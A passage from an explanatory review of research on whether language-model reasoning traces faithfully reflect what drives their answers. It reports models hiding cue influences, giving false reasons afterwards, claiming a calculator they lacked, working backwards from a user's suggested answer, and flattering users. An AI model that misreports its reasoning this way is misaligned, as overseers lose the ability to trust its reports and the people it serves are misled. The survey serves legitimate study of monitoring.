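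All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also followed the cue without recording the decision more often with tools, by 3 to 21 points, and more often for implied preferences in 28 of 30 comparisons. A second judge from a different developer found the same pattern, though it detected more recorded decisions in every model.

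Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed user messages without recording this in their reasoning. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

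Some of the gap may come from coincidence. Each topic had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference without the cue having influenced it. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue. Answers matched the preference least often when a tool only implied it. If that cue was weaker, coincidences would make up more of the matches, and the traces for those coincidences would be accurate in not mentioning a decision to follow the preference.

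### Asking the model afterwards

Hao and colleagues inserted the influence into the trace itself. They asked three open models for lists that almost always included a particular item. For example, lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century almost always included Albert Einstein. They then added a sentence at the start of the model's trace telling it to leave that item out. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, that the model hated humans, or a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model continued as if it had written the sentence. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

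| Model | Still listed the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Later gave the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, every model listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the sentence clearly changed the lists. Yet the models' explanations usually gave a different reason for the omission, such as aiming for a variety of fields. This resembles the choice-blindness experiments, in which people confidently explained why they had picked a photograph they had actually rejected.

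The explanations give a false reason, which is worse than being incomplete. They are also a different kind of evidence from the hint test, because the influence was written in the trace and the model misreported it only in its later account. Someone who wants to know what influenced a model's answer should therefore read the original trace before relying on the model's later explanation.

The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. They seem to include every list produced after an insertion, even lists that still contained the item, for which the question "why didn't you mention it?" makes no sense. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists without the item, counting only those lists would raise its rate from 35% to about 63% for plausible reasons, but only from 5% to 7% for extreme ones.

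Hao and colleagues say the models conceal the influence, and report internal activity associated with deception. But developers train models not to express hatred of people, and that training alone could make them avoid repeating the extreme reason. The models disclosed plausible reasons much more often, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Omission is not falsehood

A trace can leave out a hint and still describe part of what produced the answer. Suppose a hint giving a professor's opinion leads a model to generate an argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B. A trace that includes the argument but omits the opinion would still mislead a reader who needed to know about the opinion.

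Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses such incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. They had three small models answer each hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. If *n* answers moved to the hint and *c* of their traces mentioned it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

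where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% with 16 traces. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra traces barely helped with hints in metadata or black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that many traces omit the hint for brevity. That is possible, but more attempts raise the chance of at least one mention no matter why traces omit the hint. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time. The result shows that Gemma could mention the professor, but someone who reads only one trace would usually see no mention.

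They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning in the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint. The hint test can't detect this. It measures only whether a trace discloses one known influence, so it can't show that the trace's stated reasons had no effect, or that a trace that mentions the hint is accurate about anything else.

### Contradictions without planted cues

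Hint tests may not represent ordinary use, because people rarely include a false answer key with a question they want answered. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Exactly one answer should be yes, but some models repeatedly answered yes to both or no to both, and gave reasons for each answer.

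For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 99% of the time when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the trace shown in the paper, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no 63% of the time, reasoning that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

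The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions about properties such as location, length and release date, with 10 answers to each question. They used three conditions to separate a systematic lean from random mistakes. The model had to answer one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than its reverse. It also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions. Finally, that lean had to favor the wrong answer on the question the model answered worse.

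| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

These are percentages of all pairs, while a hint-test score is a percentage of only the answers that a cue changed. DeepSeek-R1's 0.37% is therefore consistent with it often failing to mention hints.

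The lowest rates may reflect ambiguous questions rather than unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs, or about 97, remained ambiguous after filtering, so the same answer to both questions might be defensible. DeepSeek-R1 met the conditions on only 18 pairs, and Claude with thinking on 2. Ambiguity can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's 13% rate.

Another possibility is that the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls, so that its reasoning is genuine but starts from different facts each time. This could explain many of the cases, because in about half of the pairs for a typical model, the facts changed but the style of argument did not. In about 18%, however, the model used the same facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river. In those cases, it seems more likely that the model chose an answer first and then produced an argument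 to justify it.

### Loan applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to ordinary use. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. A language model suggested details that might matter, such as religion or fluency in Spanish, and rewrote the applications to make each detail more or less prominent. The researchers then checked whether this changed the decisions and whether the models cited the detail as a reason in their traces. They reported details that had a statistically significant effect but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

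Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

Here too, some decisions would have changed by chance. Suppose that adding the religion changed 10% of decisions from rejection to approval and 6.3% from approval to rejection. The net difference would be the 3.7 points, but religion might have caused fewer than a quarter of these changes. In the other cases, there would have been no influence of religion to mention, so the 12.4% may understate how often Claude cited religion when it mattered.

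## Does the model's answer depend on the steps it writes?

In the hint test, researchers change the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the change. To test whether the answer depends on the written steps, they change the trace instead and check whether the answer changes. The answer often changes on hard questions, but on easy ones the model tends to give the same answer however they change the trace, and this result is hard to interpret.

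### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. The model wrote about four sentences of reasoning before answering each multiple-choice question. In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer straight away. In the second, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In the third, they reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and in the fourth, they replaced all of it with dots.

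In one question, 30% of people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written steps, the model then calculated 6%. That wasn't an option, so it chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

The table shows results for four of the eight sets of questions. Each score is an average over the places where the researchers made the edit, from 0 (the edit never changed the answer) to 1 (it always did).

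| Questions | Accuracy, no trace → trace | Score for cutting the trace | Score for adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer nearly all of the science questions without a trace, so it isn't surprising that cutting the trace made little difference. Its answers to the logic problems often depended on the trace, but the trace raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

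Replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy, much as Wei and colleagues had found. Rewording the trace made little difference, which counts against the idea that useful information was hidden in the model's exact wording.

On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less faithful in larger models on most of these tasks. But a larger model can also answer more questions correctly without writing out steps. Someone who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out an honest calculation, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

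The same problem affects a stricter version of the dots test used by Zaman and Srivastava. They replace the entire trace with a single "..." and score the trace as

faithfulness = 1 if the answer changes, 0 if it stays the same.

By this rule, a model that can answer an easy question with or without a trace gets a 0, even if it uses the trace when it writes one.

### When a model repairs its trace

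Reasoning models add another complication because they often detect researchers' edits. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They made seven kinds of edit, including false facts, wrong steps, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. They made each edit at five points in the trace and let the model finish its reasoning eight times.

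The models usually still reached the right answer in most of the eight attempts. After a passage about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Let me refocus" and carried on. The strongest models kept their accuracy above 99% even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them. The smallest model was much less reliable, and early edits did more harm than late ones.

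Suppose a researcher alters a trace about the $27 problem so that 0.1 × 92 comes to 0.92 instead of 9.20. The gamble's expected value would then appear to be $23.42 instead of $31.70, which is less than the sure $27. If the forecast doesn't change, the model may have ignored the calculation. It may also have corrected the mistake, which would mean that it was using the calculation. Or it may give expected value little weight when predicting what people choose.

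The rest of the trace can show that the model didn't ignore the error, for example if it writes "wait, that's not right" and redoes the sum. Researchers can also require an answer immediately after the edit, which prevents a written correction, but the model could still correct the error internally.

Von Recum and colleagues found direct evidence that such written doubts matter. Adding the word "Wait" after an early edit that switched to an unrelated topic raised models' recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points. The gain was small for most other edits.

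Rewording the trace had the opposite effect, reducing the share of sentences that expressed doubt from about 15% to about 8%. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, rewording lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems more consistently than any other edit did. It seems to have removed the hedging that prompts these models to check their work, so a drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't mean the original wording contained a secret code.

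Some of the failures may not have been caused by the edits. The researchers chose problems that every model had solved, but a model that solved a problem partly by luck could fail on its next attempt even if its trace was left unedited.

### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a way of organising these tests. Information in the prompt P can reach the answer A through the trace C, a route they write as P → C → A. It can also go directly, P → A, because the model can still read the prompt when it answers. They argue that a faithful trace has to meet three conditions:

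- **Sufficiency:** the trace settles the answer, so H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, equal to −Σ p(a | C) log₂ p(a | C) over the possible answers a.
- **Completeness:** anyone who has the trace learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This is the mutual information, equal to H(A | C) − H(A | P, C).
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

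Cutting steps from a trace or adding a mistake to it tests whether the answer depends on the written steps. The hint test checks whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. If a hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the trace, it must have affected the answer directly, not through the written steps.

To estimate the last two conditions, Jia and colleagues block the model from consulting either the prompt or the trace as it answers. They measure how far its answer probabilities move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

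D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) ÷ q(a)],

where p is the model's normal set of probabilities and q the set with something blocked. For example, suppose a question has two options and the prompt contains a hint for B. In one case the trace never uses the hint, and in the other it does.

| | Trace doesn't use the hint | Trace uses the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering B normally | 90% | 90% |
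| Chance with the prompt blocked | 20% | 88% |
| Chance with the trace blocked | 85% | 30% |
| Shift from blocking the prompt | 1.65 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Shift from blocking the trace | 0.016 bits | 1.15 bits |

For the first trace, blocking the prompt shifts the answer by 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or 1.65 bits. The trace is badly incomplete, and removing it would hardly change the answer. The second trace is nearly complete, and the answer depends on it.

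Sufficiency alone doesn't show that a trace supports the model's answer. If the first trace pointed to option A with 99% probability, its entropy would be only 0.08 bits, so it would count as sufficient even though the model answered B.

The measurements also have problems. A trace might end with "so the answer is 12" when only the prompt shows that 12 is option D. Blocking the prompt would then change the answer even if the trace accurately reflected the model's reasoning. Blocking the prompt also doesn't remove all the information that came from it, because the model computed its internal representation of each trace token while it still had access to the prompt. Those representations could carry information that the trace's words don't show.

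Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models answering questions with hints. Four language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the relevant traces, and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The measure of necessity based on blocking the trace ranked the two models in the wrong order. Entropy ranked them correctly, as did gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. This is weak evidence for those measures, because ranking two models at random would give the correct order half the time. The gradient-based measures also add up sensitivity over tokens, so a trace could score well partly because it is long.

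Training can change which route a model uses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong ones. As ordinary reinforcement learning progressed, the model's traces mentioned the hints it followed less often. A second version, in which only the trace tokens contributed directly to the training updates, followed wrong hints about as often, but the hint was visible in roughly 90% of those traces.

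### Answers that form early

If a model's answer is already fixed before it writes its steps, the steps can't be the source of that answer. Researchers look for such answers by training a probe, a small program that predicts the model's eventual answer from its activations (the numbers inside the model as it processes text).

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, cut reasoning traces short and forced an answer, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall of academic facts, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the other model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

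The researchers compared how fast the probe and the reader improved over the trace, where a difference of 0 means they improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The researchers could save up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, by stopping the model once the probe was confident. Much of the text on MMLU, the easier benchmark, was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer, although some of it may have been checking.

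Early signals also exist for a model's choices about what to do. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models to predict whether the model would use a tool, such as a weather service, to handle a request. The probes used activations from just before the first reasoning token.

The probes had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model used a tool than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

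The researchers then altered the signal. They averaged the activations over cases with and without tool use, took the difference v, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards using a tool and a negative one pushes it away. They put the share of decisions that flipped at 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest pushes, the results were:

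| Model and benchmark | Stopped using a tool | Started using a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push in an unrelated direction changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to this signal. The model often justified the new decision in its trace. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3 normally explained that it couldn't. After the push, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

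In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found a similar early signal for refusals. They gave four open reasoning models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe on the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

Later parts of the trace seldom changed the outcome. The researchers cut each trace after its first 20% and generated eight final responses from that point. They measured how open the outcome remained as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of responses that were refusals. This measure is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model. A 95/5 split gives 0.19, but the same average could also come from a minority of requests whose responses were still split almost evenly.

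Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards helping, but 71% to 92% of these switches made no statistically significant difference to the final response. The rest nearly always moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

### Why an early signal isn't a final decision

A probe may predict a refusal just by detecting that the request is blatantly harmful, even if the model's answer isn't settled yet. Ri and colleagues checked that the first word of the trace didn't reveal the outcome, but this rules out little if a model opens nearly every trace with the same word. A better test would compare the probe with a program that predicts the outcome from the request alone.

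Despite their high AUROC, the probes Ri and colleagues used had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% when making yes-or-no predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on refusals and accuracy on helpful responses. Switching reasoning on changed the most common response to as many as 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, which shows that reasoning can change what the model would otherwise have done. These changes didn't make the models better overall, because fewer wrong refusals came with more harmful responses, or the reverse.

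The steering results are also weaker evidence for an early decision than they seem. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the steering direction from activations before the reasoning began, but they applied it throughout the prompt and the reasoning. Steering could therefore have worked by changing the steps the model wrote.

The study's comparison of Qwen3 with and without reasoning suggests that the model's decision to use a tool partly depended on the steps it wrote. On When2Call, the strongest push on its activations made it start using a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning on, but only 29% with reasoning off. Switching reasoning off shouldn't have halved the effect if the trace only justified a decision already made. Researchers could test the early decision by itself by pushing only the activations before the first reasoning token.

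### Which steps matter?

A trace can influence the answer even if most of its steps don't. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps by generating 50 continuations from each point in a trace. If V is the share that reach the original final answer before a step and Q is the share after it, then

advantage = Q − V.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two steps looked almost equally important in the text. The first time, it proposed rechecking the setup, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, which raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

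Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of a small Qwen3 model's steps were consequential with reasoning mode off, and the share was lower with reasoning mode on.

They then tested whether language models could find these steps by reading the text. Without special training, even the best did poorly. After training, the models picked out the 0.5% of steps they rated most important. In traces that led to wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these picks were consequential, close to the most that the noisy measurements allowed. In traces that led to right answers, only 8% to 16% were, though about 72% should have been possible. It seems to be easier to spot where a solution went wrong than what made it work. These results don't show how well people would do.

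A model's forecast can depend on a step that has no advantage. If the model would calculate the $31.70 in every continuation, writing it down doesn't change the chance of any particular forecast, so the step's advantage is zero even if the forecast depends on it completely. Advantage measures how surprising a helpful step is, so the error test is a better way to find out whether the model needs the step.

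For the same reason, a trace that is likely to end correctly from the first step onwards doesn't show that the model had already solved the problem. With reasoning on, the share of such traces rose from 24% to 61%, which Du and colleagues take to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began. But a model that reliably works out the answer in writing would show the same pattern, just as a good student is likely to pass an exam but still has to work out the answers.

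The same method also shows that a hint can make reasoning redundant. In one test, a model judged whether the person telling an anecdote had been in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning traces contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested an answer.

### Conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning

Even when a model needs its steps, its conclusion may not be the one they support. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with models playing poker. Before each move, the model had to write its equity (its estimated share of the pot, on average, from the strength of its hand), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are

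cost of staying in ÷ (pot + cost of staying in),

so paying 10 chips to compete for a pot of 50 gives 10 ÷ 60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call, which means matching the current bet.

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. Its rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above 0.217. It called instead, on the grounds that the hand had only marginal strength.

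Such misapplied rules made up 33% of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. The rest came from poor estimates of equity or were close calls. Of all the decisions with complete reasoning, 11.3% of Haiku's and 3.1% of DeepSeek's were errors caused by misapplied rules.

The models' moves almost always matched their stated decisions. Haiku's move differed from its labelled decision 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek's 1.4%. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", gave a figure of 26% for Haiku, because models often mention moves they later reject.

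Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. This is partly because raising is the boldest move, so when the rule is to raise, any departure from it has to be more cautious. The caution may also have been sensible, since the rule is a crude guide to poker and a weak hand against several opponents can be a good reason not to raise. Haiku may have been playing by a better rule than the one it had to write down, in which case the trace would be a poor account of sound reasoning.

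When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Checking for misapplications requires an explicit rule, but a reason such as "people dislike risk" doesn't provide one.

### Tracing the computation itself

The most direct evidence comes from studying the model's internal activity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, researchers identified patterns of activity that correspond to things such as particular numbers, then mapped how these patterns influenced one another and the output.

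When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the map showed it computing the square root of 64, as its trace suggested. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but their map was incomplete and could have missed one.

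In a third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The map showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the internal patterns for 4 or 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the model wrote steps that ended at that answer instead.

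The researchers chose these examples because their method worked on them, so they don't show how common such reasoning is. But the third case shows a limit of every test that only measures whether the answer depends on the trace. If the model multiplied the written 0.8 by 5 to get its final answer, the answer depended on that step, and the trace contained all the information needed to reach it. The trace could therefore be sufficient, complete and necessary, yet still misstate where the 0.8 came from.

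## Does an explanation let a reader predict the model's other answers?

A researcher could have caught Claude 3.5 Haiku's made-up cosine without looking inside the model. Anyone who believed the model's written reasoning would expect the final answer to stay at 4 even if the user suggested another number, because the cosine of 23,423 doesn't depend on what the user suggests. But the model's answer changed to match the suggestion.

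Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's answers to altered questions after reading its explanation. Suppose a model writes that it chose flat A over flat B because A was cheaper. To test this explanation, a researcher raises A's price above B's and asks a reader, who may be a person or another language model, which flat the model will choose now. Based on the explanation, the reader should predict B. The researcher then gives the model the new prices and compares its choice with the prediction.

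A wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the stated reason was false. Imagine that the model scores each flat by the rule

score = −100 × price + 60 × daylight,

with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Prices run from $800 to $1,200, so A at $900 counts as 0.25 and B at $1,000 as 0.5. A's daylight is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. A wins by 31 points, and 25 of them come from its price, so "because it was cheaper" is a fair summary. If A's price rises to $1,020, A is the dearer flat but still wins by 1 point because of its daylight. Only at a higher price, such as $1,100, does the model switch to B. The explanation was true, but it left out how much price mattered.

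### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, separated two qualities of an explanation. Precision is the share of a reader's predictions that turn out to be right, counting only the questions that the explanation allows the reader to answer. Generality is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions.

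If a model says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", its explanation covers many questions but wrongly implies that the model will also say penguins can fly. An explanation that mentions only eagles would be less likely to mislead readers, but it would help them predict fewer of the model's other answers. The formula measures how varied the covered questions are rather than how many there are, so an explanation that covers two very different questions can score higher than one that covers ten similar ones.

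The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now mainly of historical interest. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it would not be hard to find.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01). People's plausibility ratings correlated 0.39 with one another, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by how convincing an explanation is.

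Some of the errors may have come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A reader told that omnivores can use chopsticks will infer that pigs can, but a model that doesn't know pigs are omnivores could answer no without contradicting itself.

### How much does the explanation add?

A precision of 80% is less impressive if readers can predict nearly as well without the explanation. They often can, because similar questions tend to get similar answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five language models predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation, and calculated

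gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the gain is 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each altered question came from the same real dataset as the original and differed from it in at most two details. The gains in predicting the models' answers ranged from 11% to 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

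Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different runs, so no explanation could have brought the gain to 100%. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 78%. The model's own explanations achieved 36%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't judge faithfulness from single runs because of this variation.

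People seem to benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

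Language models that made the same kind of predictions improved by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average. But they could apparently decline to guess, so part of that improvement may come from guessing more often. The size of the improvement also depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

The method works best when there are only a few possible answers. As *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, someone who knows that a model's summaries include the key event can predict that a summary will mention the Olympic opening ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording.

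### A formal condition for traces

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal version of the test for reasoning traces. The model receives a prompt p, writes a trace c and gives an answer a. The researcher changes whatever c presented as decisive to make a new prompt p′, and the model answers a′. The score is

φ = 0 if c explains how a′ compares with a, and −1 if it doesn't.

Averaging φ over repeated answers accounts for randomness. If A's price rises to $1,100 and the model switches to B in nine of ten attempts, the average φ is −0.1.

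This condition tests only the reasons that a trace gives. Suppose the model also favours whichever flat the prompt lists first. A trace that mentions only the price could pass every test in which the researcher changes the price, even though it omits the effect of the order. The hint test is better suited to finding such omissions.

The test also works only if the trace implies something definite. If a model forecasts that 60% of people will take the sure $27 because "people dislike risk", its forecast should fall when the gamble is made less risky, but the trace doesn't imply by how much. Passing the test would also be evidence only that the trace explains the model's forecast, not that it explains the participants' choices.

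Pres and colleagues want developers to train models to meet conditions like this one. They distinguish between changing a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour and changing its behaviour to fit its descriptions. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy such a condition in useless ways. A model that always chose the first flat on the list, and gave the flat's position as its reason, would satisfy the condition perfectly. They therefore suggest combining this training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far it can change the model.

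### Training traces to be predictive

Hase and Potts (2026) used a reader's predictions as a training signal in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their main experiments, they added a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and had the model answer with and without it. A second model, the simulator, read the question with the cue and the first model's trace and answer, then predicted the first model's answer without the cue.

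When the simulator was wrong, the first model rewrote its own trace to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the simulator. Training made the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The process was repeated with the updated model for up to six rounds.

A trace could also fail by blaming a cue that had no effect, so the score combines two rates:

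score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

A simulator that never flagged a cue would score 0. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. The improvement carried over to cues that were not in its training. Asking for faithful reasoning, or even describing the test in the prompt, worked much less well.

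The training did not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether eating her husband's last donut was really a big deal and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model's trace mentioned her opinion and described the act as minor, but didn't include that her opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model gave reasons in its trace why it was a big deal, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and ended with the same answer as before, so a reader could now tell that it was still flattering the user.

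The model may be able to write such a trace without special insight into its own workings, by working out what it would answer on the merits and noticing that its final answer differs.

The method worked much less well in other settings:

- **Cues against an answer.** When a cue marked an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.
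- **General changes to a question.** When the altered question asked about different things or reversed "most" and "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. It didn't improve at all on MMLU's academic questions.
- **Transfer between the two.** Training with cues did not help with general changes, or the reverse.

On two of the four datasets with general changes, the small gain came about because training had made the model's answers easier to predict, not because the traces were better. The simulator also improved when it was given only the model's original answer.

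Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, turned to mistakes and oddities from real conversations for a broader source of training data. For example, when Gemma-3-27B read a function called randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers' system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

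The researchers trained models to predict whether an edit like this would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and hint questions not used in training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. This is a practical problem because an explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test, whereas someone who already has an edit in mind can simply try it.

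### Asking a model for its decision weights

The flat example would have been easier to predict if the model had reported how much weight it gave to price and daylight. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can do this. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, by drawing a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. A character always chose the option with the higher total:

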